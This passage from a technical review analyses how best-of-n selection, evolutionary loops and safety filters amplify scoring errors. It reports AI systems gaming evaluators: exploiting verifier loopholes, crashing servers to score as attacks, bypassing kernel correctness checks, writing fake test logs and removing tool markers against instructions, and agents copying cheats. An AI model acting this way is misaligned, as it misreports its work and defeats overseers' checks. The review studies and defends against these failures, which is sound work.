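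| Verifier error | Safe completions, old → new weights | Episodes with a violation, old → new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

When the object positions were wrong, the fitted weight for safety was zero, so the recalibrated system ignored its safety score. The procedure maximised a single total of safety and progress, and the noisy safety predictions apparently did not help increase that total. Developers who recalibrate a verifier this way should check the fitted safety weight.

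### Why more candidates did harm in only one study

Pool size is the most obvious difference. Bhandari and colleagues stopped at eight candidates, while the declines that Khattar and colleagues highlight occur as the pool grows from five or 30 candidates to 50 or 75. The robot results therefore don't contradict the finding that small pools were harmless for command-line agents, but that finding provides little evidence about large pools.

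The quality of the scores also differed. With wrong object positions, the scores of the robot's candidates at a single decision had a standard deviation of 0.110, compared with about 0.023 under the other two errors. If the smaller figure is close to the real variation in quality, noise accounted for about 95% of the variance with wrong positions, and by the earlier formula for normally distributed errors, only about 5% of the winner's lead was real. The language models that chose commands were much better informed. They were stronger than the proposers, and the rise in pass rates shows that they often recognised the better command.

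The studies also measured different failures. Without selection, 10.3% of robot episodes contained a violation, but only 0.9% of passing command-line attempts contained a detected shortcut, so a command-line selector had few chances to pick an exploit. Both systems rewarded progress and could select a tempting step because it advanced the task. The robot's verifier had a separate safety score, whereas the command selectors' instructions didn't specify which methods were allowed.

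Khattar and colleagues knew exactly which errors they had introduced and could rescore the chosen movements with an accurate simulation. Their evidence about the scorer's role is therefore unusually clean, but a learned verifier on a real robot may have milder or worse errors. Bhandari and colleagues studied a realistic selector with unknown errors and had to rely on another language model to find the exploits.

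Neither study used a proposer that cheats often, such as the models at the bottom of Gray Swan's ranking, or one trained to exploit its grader. Neither counted exploits while replacing a strong language-model selector with a weak one. Bhandari and colleagues' method of comparing the selector's choices with random picks could provide a more direct test. If a judge labelled every candidate command as honest or a shortcut, including those the agent never ran, researchers could measure how often the selector prefers shortcuts even when very few attempts end in one.

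## Loops that build on selected candidates

When an agent selects a command at every turn, the selected commands change its environment, which affects what the proposer writes next. An evolutionary loop influences the proposer more directly, by prompting the model to improve a candidate that scored well. Whatever produced the high score can carry over into the next round, even if it was an exploit.

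### How evolutionary program search works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, used it on 67 mathematical problems. It keeps a population of programs and repeats four steps:

1. The system picks some of the higher-scoring programs as parents.
2. A language model rewrites them, guided by the user's description of the problem.
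3. An evaluator, usually an ordinary program supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores it.
4. The better new programs join the population and can become parents themselves.

In mathematics, the programs usually search for an answer instead of writing one down directly. Each has a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. A single call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of constructions. The number of programs understates the optimization pressure, because the evaluator has to score every construction they try correctly.

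If the loop always rewrote the best program, it could get stuck on an early success, so many systems also rewrite weaker ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a typical rule, used in a system called Vesper. Vesper has five separate populations, or islands, of at most five programs each. It picks the program to rewrite, or parent, from the top fifth of an island 70% of the time and from the rest 30% of the time. After every 50 programs, it copies the best ones to neighbouring islands. When an island is full, its top fifth is one program, so its best program is the parent of 70% of its new candidates.

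### How one exploit takes over

In best-of-n, a second exploit is as unlikely as the first, but in a loop the first exploit can become the parent of many later candidates.

Suppose a population has 100 programs, each generation replaces the last, and the system picks parents by the same 70/30 rule. One program contains an exploit, and the scorer ranks it above every program without it. It is one of 20 programs in the top fifth, so it is the parent of 3.5% of the next generation. If every rewrite keeps the exploit, the share of programs with it grows by a factor of 3.5 per generation until they fill the top fifth, and then more slowly. The table shows the expected growth with and without a check that removes some of these programs before they can become parents.

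| Generation | No check | Check catches half | Check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 12% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 43% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 79% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 92% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 97% | 56% | 0.1% |

Without a check, about 326 of the 600 programs written over six generations contain the exploit. If the proposer writes the exploit once in 1,000 independent attempts, 600 such attempts would produce an average of 0.6 programs containing it.

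While the exploit is still rare, it spreads if

3.5 × r × (1 − d) > 1,

where r is the share of rewrites that keep the exploit and d is the share of copies that the check catches. The selection rule determines the factor of 3.5, the proposer determines r, and the check determines d. If every rewrite keeps the exploit, the check has to catch more than 71% of the copies. Without a check, the exploit dies out if fewer than 29% of rewrites keep it.

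The formula treats each copy as a new chance for the check to catch the exploit. But the copies all use the same exploit, so a check that misses it once may miss it every time. In that case, a check that catches 80% of exploits would stop those completely and let the other 20% spread as if there were no check.

A loop can also assemble an exploit in stages. Suppose an exploit needs three changes, and each appears in 1% of rewrites. An independent sample has a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three, so 300 samples have a 0.03% chance of including the exploit. Now suppose each change raises the score and later rewrites keep it. A loop that always rewrites the best program so far, with 100 candidates in each of three generations, then has a 25% chance of finding the exploit.

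An exploit discovered late is also harder to recover from in a loop. With a pool of independent samples, developers can repair the scorer and rescore the other samples, most of which don't use the exploit. In the example above, nearly the whole sixth generation descends from the exploit, so developers would have to restart from an earlier generation. The loop doesn't change the model, though, as training on selected outputs would.

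### Exploits in mathematical searches

Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve used loopholes in the setup instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes came from verifiers that checked only finitely many points when a condition had to hold at infinitely many. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the verifier checks only a grid of points, a program can return a function that is negative between them. Other loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models used in some setups.

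The paper's general advice is to design verifiers more carefully. The team also had evidence from outside the loop for one group of constructions. A second AI system derived a formula for the size of each construction, and the team compared the formula's predictions with the sizes AlphaEvolve had recorded. In one case, a third system turned the argument into a proof that an exact checker could verify.

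Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Reward hacking was a frequent failure. One user reported that a program had defined its own kind of list and changed what the list's length meant. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but this program changed what the function measured.

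The developers responded with a critique agent, a model that reads each setup before launch and looks for known loopholes. Users could also run a short local test first. Exploits still appeared during the searches, so the mathematicians often started a brief trial run, watched for suspicious progress, and restarted with a tighter evaluator. The study's evidence is the users' accounts, without a count of the exploits or a measure of how many the critique agent prevented.

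Part of the difficulty is that evolutionary search needs scores that reward partial progress. In one experiment, the aim was to complete a task with as few hyperplanes as possible, and the search stalled because the score changed only when the number of hyperplanes fell. The developers suggested rewarding constructions that nearly worked, but the mathematician warned that a 99% solution to this kind of problem may look nothing like a complete one. Georgiev and colleagues found that smoothly varying scores sometimes guided the search better than all-or-nothing ones. Smooth scores let the loop improve candidates gradually, but they also let it keep raising its score with constructions that will never meet the requirement.

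### Crashed servers and lucky scores

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve in work on misuse of Gemini models. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers searched for better probes and, separately, for a prompt that would produce attacks to test the probes.

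In early runs of the search for attacks, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the scorer by making an attack so long that it crashed the server running the model. The scorer counted the missing response as a successful attack. The team changed the metric to count a missing response as a failure, which reduced the problem.

The search for probes tried about 2,500 designs, and its scores were noisy. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early improvement came from lucky starts. This is the winner's curse again, with the added problem that the search builds new designs from the lucky ones. The team reduced the noise by training each design several times. On test data, the final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the starting design, which was a smaller improvement than in the scores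 inside the loop.

Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with small runs, tracking measures that the loop doesn't optimize, and repairing the evaluator before each larger run. A growing gap between the loop's own score and an outside measure can reveal both exploits and noise.

### Sakana AI's two cases

In February 2025, Sakana AI published the AI CUDA Engineer, which used an evolutionary loop to speed up *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside testers could not confirm them. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the exploit let it avoid the check for correct kernel output.

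Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests kernels under more varied conditions. The paper also presents kernels that pass the tests of an existing benchmark, KernelBench, with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, so the weakness was not limited to Sakana's own evaluation code.

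The company also worked with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia to develop a coding agent that rewrites its own software. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how the system keeps an archive of agent versions, tests each on programming tasks, and can create new versions from any of them. The archive keeps versions that score worse than their parents, and some of these led to later breakthroughs. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

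Some versions wrote a fake log of running and passing tests. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested. The developers gave the system a new goal, to stop inventing tool results. Their scorer relied on markers that the software added whenever the agent actually used a tool. Many versions addressed the problem, but some removed the markers despite an instruction not to, and one of these got a perfect score without solving the problem.

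The developers noticed the hacking because the archive records every change to the code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that such hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the functions that checked for invented tool use. Hiding these functions gives the proposer less information about the scorer but doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

### Loops with a language model as the judge

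*Vibe Building* (2026) comes closest to testing the scorer alone. In it, a language model designs building structures and revises them until they meet a building code. The researchers replaced the usual simulator-based scorer with a judging model that was given the design and the code's limits but no simulator output, and kept everything else the same.

With the original scorer, 77.8% of the designs passed, and all of those that passed complied. With the judge, 49.4% passed, but only 20.6% complied. The judge also led the proposer to use 44.4% of the evaluations on misdirected repairs. A stronger judge had almost the same share of false acceptances (56.9%, compared with 58.4%). The proposer could produce compliant designs, so the change of scorer explains the drop. But the judge had less information than the original scorer as well as different abilities, and the experiment doesn't separate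 the effects of the two.

A loop can also exploit a judge by rewriting a prompt. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running such loops for reviewing contracts, compliance documents and code. In one, an agent found defects and explained them, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi compares this with the reward hacking that Pan and colleagues described in 2024 in feedback loops, including self-refinement, where a model repeatedly revises its own output.

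In other cases, a loop turned one scoring error into lasting damage. A data-processing bug labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent had correctly reported the omission, so the optimizer removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt to make its answer match the label. In a search for a better judge, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, so the software replaced each one with a rating of 3 out of 5. Those ratings were closer to the human average than the original judge's, so the loop accepted the broken prompt.

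Rewriting the rubric in four rounds did not make the judge agree with the reference scores more often. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi then put fixed rules above the judge. They limit the size of each change, reject instructions to use forbidden tools, and check that the prompt still produces the required format. These rules, two other safeguards, and the reversal of changes that lowered the pass rate together blocked 13 changes in about 50 rounds. Wahi reports no comparison runs without the rules, and a boilerplate introduction could meet all the format and size limits.

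### Cheating that spreads through what agents read

In these loops the model's weights stay the same, so an exploit persists only through what the system stores and shows to the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested that route in 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the test, or violate its instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

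In the main experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. When the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The size of the effect depended on the model.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
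| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Luna's high starting rate of cheating came mostly from telling it, in one sentence of the instructions, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated when given that sentence and an empty record, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

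An agent could learn a method from an accepted cheat, or it could infer that the team permits cheating. Vaid separated these two effects by showing agents the same code with different labels. When the record included a note that an audit had later overturned the approval, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Apparent permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

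An evolutionary loop's prompt typically shows the model earlier programs chosen for their high scores, which supplies both the method and the approval. If the rates in the table were the share of rewrites that keep an exploit, all three models would be well above the 29% needed for it to spread in the earlier example, and Claude Opus 5.5 would be at zero. But Vaid's agents wrote their own solutions rather than editing a parent program, so the rates in a real loop could be higher.

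The habit of cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Clearing the context removed most of this difference. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one was set to cheat in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12%. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating did not spread on every task.

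### A loop in which cheating became rarer

Selection can also work against exploits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that rewrites the software around an AI research agent. The agent tries to improve programs using a public score. AIDE² then grades the agent on private data the agent never sees, and keeps a rewrite only if the private grade improves. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

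The team measured reward hacking on a type of task not used for selection. Each agent wrote kernels to run fast in an isolated test, and the team then inserted them into programs that train neural networks to see how much of the speedup remained. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version accepted at step 47 and 32% for the final version. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

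The same model wrote the kernels throughout, so the change came from the software around it. A plausible explanation is that the loop selected on private grades. An agent whose gains exist only in the public score does badly on private data, so the loop tends to reject the software that produced those gains. However, Srikanth and colleagues did not run the loop with selection on public scores, and they can't say which rewrites lowered the rate.

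The final agent's prompts included a reminder that hidden data would decide the score and that robust solutions were preferable. Another addition, a penalty for unusually high scores, never changed which candidate the agent chose. The rates come from 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the fall from 55% to 32% amounts to nine combinations. The fall is suggestive, but chance could account for a good part of it.

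The loop's final agent also contained a patch that stopped one task's private scoring script from crashing whenever a single test case failed. The patch was useful, but it shows that the agent's software could alter the program that graded it.

### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

Vesper uses a more direct defence. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that the second agent flags cannot become parents.

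Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on a standard problem, placing 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636. They ran each setting twice with the same budget of 40 million tokens. In some settings, the proposer could also read a database of earlier attempts.

| Proposer | Database | Check | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
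|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

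The check improved what the system would return. Without it, the highest-scoring program from GPT-5.2-codex had an impossible score of more than 10 billion. For the last column, the researchers removed such programs afterwards by rejecting any score above 3.

The best valid scores don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that the check also helped GPT-5.2-codex search better. They were equal in one comparison and lower with the check in the other. The check used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. The exploits may have done so little damage because this model reached the level of the best known results after only about a tenth of the budget. On a harder problem, exploits would have more time to take over before the search found a good solution.

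The same check flagged many programs from the stronger model and none of roughly 376 from the weaker one. Ishibashi and colleagues infer that more capable models produce more exploits, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. The weaker model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, did all the checking, including of its own programs, and nobody measured how many exploits it missed.

The stronger model's flagged share was twice as high when it could read the database, which fits Vaid's finding that exploits spread through shared records. With two runs per setting, this could be chance. Vesper adds a program to the database only if it passes the check, so an exploit could spread this way only if the check missed it.

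## Safety filters placed before the ranking

Vesper's check removes suspected exploits before the system chooses which programs to build on. A chat system can protect its users in a similar way, by removing unsafe answers before it chooses which one to return. The usual design has four steps:

1. The proposer writes n answers to the same prompt.
2. A safety model, the *filter*, rates each answer, and the system drops those rated below a threshold.
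3. A reward model scores the remaining answers.
4. The system returns the one with the highest score. If no answer passed the filter, it *abstains*, for instance by giving a standard refusal.

*LaMDA* (2022) describes an early version, in which a single Google dialogue model both wrote and rated the candidates. After dropping those with low predicted safety, the system ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting). The formula had no safety term because the filter was meant to have already removed unsafe candidates.

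Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse what happens when the filter makes mistakes. They define *safety hacking* as returning an unsafe answer that passes the learned filter, as when the robot verifier missed unsafe choices. Abstaining doesn't count as safety hacking. The filter first lets some unsafe answers into the pool by mistake, and the ranking then makes them more or less likely to be picked.

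### How unsafe answers get into the pool

The first stage depends on both the proposer and the filter. The precision formula for verifiers applies here, with safe answers in place of correct ones. The unsafe share of the accepted answers, κ, is one minus the precision.

*TRACE* (2026) gives realistic error rates for filters. It tested 18 safety models on answers from four language models, two of which had been edited to stop them refusing. The most balanced filter accepted 10.6% of the unsafe answers and rejected 14.8% of the safe ones. With that filter, κ, the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, is 0.13% when 1% of the proposer's answers are unsafe, 1.4% when 10% are, and 11% when half are.

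Many filters do worse, partly because answers are harder to judge than prompts. Of the 18 models, 14 were best at judging prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports the same difference on all three benchmarks that label both prompts and answers. Even the best filters in *TRACE* performed poorly when attackers encoded the request, for instance in Base64.

A larger pool also gives unsafe answers more chances to pass. If the proposer writes only unsafe answers to a prompt and the filter accepts 10.6% of them, the chance that at least one passes is 59% at n = 8 and 97% at n = 32. With a single draw, the system would abstain 89% of the time. This calculation assumes independent errors, but answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the real increase is probably slower. The reward model cannot prevent this failure because it has no safe answer to choose.

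### When the ranking favours the filter's mistakes

If both safe and unsafe answers pass the filter, the outcome depends on which group contains the highest score. For any score t, let A be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B be the same probability for an unsafe draw. Wachi and colleagues prove that

(1 − A)^n − (1 − A − B)^n ≤ P(safety hacking) ≤ 1 − (1 − B)^n + (1 − A − B)^n.

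The left side is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted answer scores above t and no safe accepted answer does, in which case an unsafe answer must win. The right side comes from the opposite case, in which at least one safe accepted answer scores above t and no unsafe one does, so a safe answer must win. The two sides can use different values of t, each chosen to make its bound as tight as possible.

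If every safe answer scores below t, A is zero and the left side becomes 1 − (1 − B)^n, which is also the formula for a rare exploit that the scorer ranks first. With B = 1% and n = 500, the probability of safety hacking is at least 99%.

A simpler test uses nA and nB, the expected numbers of answers that score above t. If the pool averages at most 0.1 safe answers above t and at least three unsafe ones, the probability of safety hacking is at least 0.9 × (1 − e^(−3)), or about 86%. A developer with labelled answers can estimate both numbers before increasing n.

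A filter's high average accuracy does not rule out failure under best-of-n selection. In an extreme example from the paper, the proposer has two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe, and the filter accepts both. The unsafe answer occurs with probability ε and gets a slightly higher score from the reward model. With ε = 1 in 10,000, the filter judges 99.99% of draws correctly on average, and its root-mean-square error is below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-n still returns the unsafe answer half of the time at n = 6,931 and 95% of the time at about n = 30,000. With a smaller ε, the same failure rates occur at larger n.

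### One false acceptance in a hundred

The team's toy case shows that the reward model doesn't need to give unsafe answers higher scores on average. Each draw belongs to one of three groups.

| Group | Share of draws | Filter's safety rating (threshold 0.80) | True quality | Spread of the reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, accepted | 39% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, accepted | 1% | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
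| Rejected | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The reward model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero. It scores unsafe accepted answers much lower on average than safe ones, but its scores for the unsafe answers vary five times as much. In simulations, the rate of safety hacking among returned answers rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192, while average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

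At n = 8,192, the filter accepts about 3,200 safe answers and only about 82 unsafe ones, but the highest score is about 1.5 among the safe answers and about 2.6 among the unsafe ones. The table gives calculated rates for this filter and for one that accepts a tenth as many unsafe answers.

| Candidates (n) | 1% of draws unsafe but accepted | 0.1% of draws unsafe but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
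| 100 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 11% |
| 8,192 | over 99.9% | 54% |

The rate for the first filter at n = 1,000 is between 57% and 76% under the general bounds. The tenfold better filter helps a lot at moderate n, but a pool about ten times as large cancels the improvement.

Wachi and colleagues then changed one part at a time. When the system picked a random accepted answer instead of the top-scoring one, the rate stayed near 2.5% at every n, so the larger pool alone was not the cause. When the reward model's errors had the same spread on unsafe answers as on safe ones (0.2), safety hacking disappeared by n = 32. When the spread on unsafe answers was 0.6, safety hacking reached 70% at n = 8,192. With the same proposer, filter and selection rule, changing the reward model's errors on 1% of the draws was enough to turn an almost always safe system into a mostly unsafe one.

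The filter in this example rates the unsafe answers 0.90 and the safe ones 0.95. The system uses the rating only to accept or reject answers, so this difference does not affect the ranking. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts a penalty for predicted harm from the score, so that even a small difference in the safety rating affects the ranking.

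### The same answers under two reward models

The team also ran an experiment with real language models. They collected 893 prompts from three sets of harmful requests and kept 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of the 893 prompts, 228,608 in all. The filter was Meta's Llama Guard 3, which accepted an answer if it assigned at least a 95% probability that the answer was safe. The answers had no human labels, so the team used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project as the reference for which were unsafe.

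With Beaver as the first reward model, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. The share fell to 6.8% after the team replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

The two runs differed only in the reward model. They used the same candidates, filter decisions, safety labels and selection rule, so neither a less safe proposer nor a weaker filter can explain the difference between them. At n = 1 both runs must give the same result, because there is nothing to rank.

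The total can be split into two kinds of failure. In one, every answer that passed the filter was unsafe. In the other, a safe answer also passed, but an unsafe one outscored it.

| | n = 1 | n = 256, Beaver | n = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe answers passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0 | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe answers returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

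(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The first row depends only on the proposer and the filter. It falls as n grows because a larger pool nearly always contains a safe answer that passes the filter. With the same candidates and filter, a reward model that always scored safe answers above unsafe ones would have cut the total to 1.6%. With Beaver, nearly nine in ten of the unsafe answers returned were chosen when a safe one was available. Reducing the remaining 1.6% would require a better proposer or filter.

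The second row must start at zero because a single answer has no competitors, so its increase alone doesn't show that the ranking did harm. A random choice among the accepted answers is a better baseline, and Beaver's rate exceeded it by a growing margin as n increased. Beaver's own scores also rose, while GPT-5 mini, which rated safety and usefulness together, gave the selected answers lower scores.

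Beaver's training helps explain its preference. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. When the question was how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer counted as more helpful than a refusal. The project trained Beaver's reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings, and used the two together. On the safety questions in *RewardBench* (2024), which ask for the better of two answers, the reward model scored 29.4% and the cost model 81.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Skywork's model scored 96.7% on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a different test where guessing gives 25%.

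Beaver's developers never meant it to judge safety, but it is a fair choice here because a developer who has a separate safety filter may well choose a reward model that measures only helpfulness, just as LaMDA's ranking formula ignored safety. On harmful requests, such a reward model tends to give its highest scores to the answers that the filter most needs to catch.

The team repeated the Beaver run with Google's ShieldGemma as the filter, set to accept about the same share of answers as Llama Guard. Unsafe answers rose from 12.1% at n = 1 to 14.8% at n = 256, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. At n = 256, changing the filter moved the result by 1.4 points, while changing the reward model moved it by 6.6. The team compared only two filters, so this doesn't mean that filters matter less in general. In *TRACE*, both filters were well behind the best ones at judging answers.

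The rates are far below those in the toy case, perhaps because many pools had no unsafe answer to select. In the ShieldGemma run, only about 39% of the answered prompts had both safe and unsafe accepted answers in the pool of 256, and most of the rest had only safe ones. Where both were present, an unsafe answer won in 35% of cases. All the prompts were harmful requests, so ordinary use should produce lower rates. The HarmBench classifier also mislabels some answers, and a reward model could favour those.

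### Limiting how strongly the ranking can concentrate

Wachi and colleagues propose *constrained pessimistic sampling* to protect against an unfavourable reward model. It clips the scores to a range of width R so that no outlier can dominate, then chooses among the answers that pass the filter using the chi-squared-regularized rule that Huang and colleagues tested. As a result, no answer is more than 1 + R/β times as likely to be chosen as it would be under a random choice from the accepted pool, where β is again the rule's caution setting.

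For every n, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

κ + √((R/β) × κ × (1 − κ)),

where κ is again the unsafe share of accepted answers. In the toy case, with κ = 2.5%, R = 4 and β = 1, this gives 34%. The cap on the weights also implies a simpler limit, (1 + R/β) × κ, which is tighter here at 12.5%. The simulated rate was between 1.5% and 2.4% at every pool size, compared with almost 100% for ordinary best-of-n at n = 8,192.

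The protection weakens as β gets smaller and the rule comes closer to picking the highest score. At n = 8,192, the rate was 1.5% with β = 1, 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02. True quality was highest with β between 0.5 and 1.

In the language-model experiment, the method stayed closer to the random baseline than best-of-n did when Beaver ranked the answers. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers more often than best-of-n (8.7% versus 6.8% at n = 256). Skywork mostly gave its highest scores to safe answers, so limiting its influence also limited this benefit. The method cannot identify which accepted answers are the filter's mistakes.

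The choice therefore depends on how well developers know their reward model. If labelled answers show that the highest-scoring ones are safe, ordinary best-of-n may be safer at the pool sizes tested. A small sample of labels is weak evidence about much larger pools, but the limit on concentration still holds there, provided κ stays the same.

The analysis also assumes that the proposer draws its answers independently, so it covers a choice among whole agent attempts but not tree search or evolutionary loops, where earlier scores influence later candidates. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods would amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

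### What changes if the ranking comes first

A system can also rank all n answers first and then apply the filter, working down from the top answer until one passes. This returns the same answer as filtering first, because the first accepted answer in descending order of score is the highest-scoring accepted answer. The two methods are equivalent only if the filter judges each answer on its own and the system breaks ties the same way in both.

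Filtering first and ranking first differ only in the compute they use, so developers can choose the order that uses less without affecting safety. Llama Guard accepted about 83% of answers on the calibration prompts. With 256 candidates, filtering first takes 256 filter calls and about 212 reward-model calls. Ranking first takes 256 reward-model calls and, if acceptance is unrelated to the score, an average of about 1.2 filter calls to find an accepted answer.

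The result changes if the system abstains as soon as the filter rejects the top answer. Any answer this system returns has the highest score of all n and has passed the filter, so a system that filtered first would return the same answer from the same candidates. Abstaining therefore never produces an answer, safe or unsafe, that filtering first would not, and it often produces no answer.

Abstaining after a set number of rejections can make unsafe outputs much less likely when the reward model favours unsafe answers. Suppose a pool contains 20 unsafe answers that all rank above the safe ones, and the filter independently accepts each unsafe answer with probability 10%. A system that moves down the ranking until the filter accepts an answer returns an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A system that abstains after the first rejection returns an unsafe answer 10% of the time and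 no answer the other 90%. If it abstains after three rejections instead, the probability of an unsafe answer is 27%.

Abstaining helps much less if the filter accepts the unsafe answers with the highest scores. In the toy case at n = 8,192, the top answer in the whole pool is almost always an unsafe one that the filter accepted, because the rejected answers score lower. The system would then hardly ever abstain, and nearly all its answers would still be unsafe.

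A system that abstains when the filter rejects its top answer can have a higher share of unsafe answers among those it returns than a system that filters before ranking. Suppose that in 100 requests the filter accepts a safe top answer 50 times, accepts an unsafe one five times, and rejects the top answer 45 times. If moving down the ranking would replace those 45 rejections with 44 safe answers and one unsafe one, filtering first returns six unsafe answers out of 100, or 6%. Abstaining returns five out of 55, or 9.1%. A comparison of the two designs should therefore count unsafe answers per request and report how often each system answers.

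## Safety checks inside generation, inside the score and before execution

A filter on finished answers can only accept or reject what the proposer has written. Developers can also check the text while the model is writing it, or build safety into the score used to pick the winner. With agents, they can limit which tools the model receives or review each action just before it runs. These checks use different information, and selection affects their errors differently.

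### Checking every token

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, check each token before adding it to the answer. They define the *value* of an unfinished answer as the probability that it will end up safe if the model continues as usual. A small network estimates this value from the model's internal activity. At each position, the system takes these steps:

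1. The model draws K candidate tokens.
2. The network estimates the value of the answer with each candidate added.
3. The system keeps the first candidate whose value reaches a threshold c.
4. If no candidate reaches c, the system keeps the one with the highest value.

Step 3 takes the first acceptable token rather than the best one, so a larger K doesn't favour overrated tokens. But Step 4 takes a maximum, which brings back the winner's curse. The team compared value-filtered decoding with controlled decoding, which weights each token by e^(λ × value), much as soft best-of-n weights whole answers. Any overestimate raises a token's chances in controlled decoding, whereas an error in value-filtered decoding matters only if it moves a token across the threshold.

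The filter sometimes interferes with an answer that would have been safe anyway. If the value estimates are exact and the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance of this is at most

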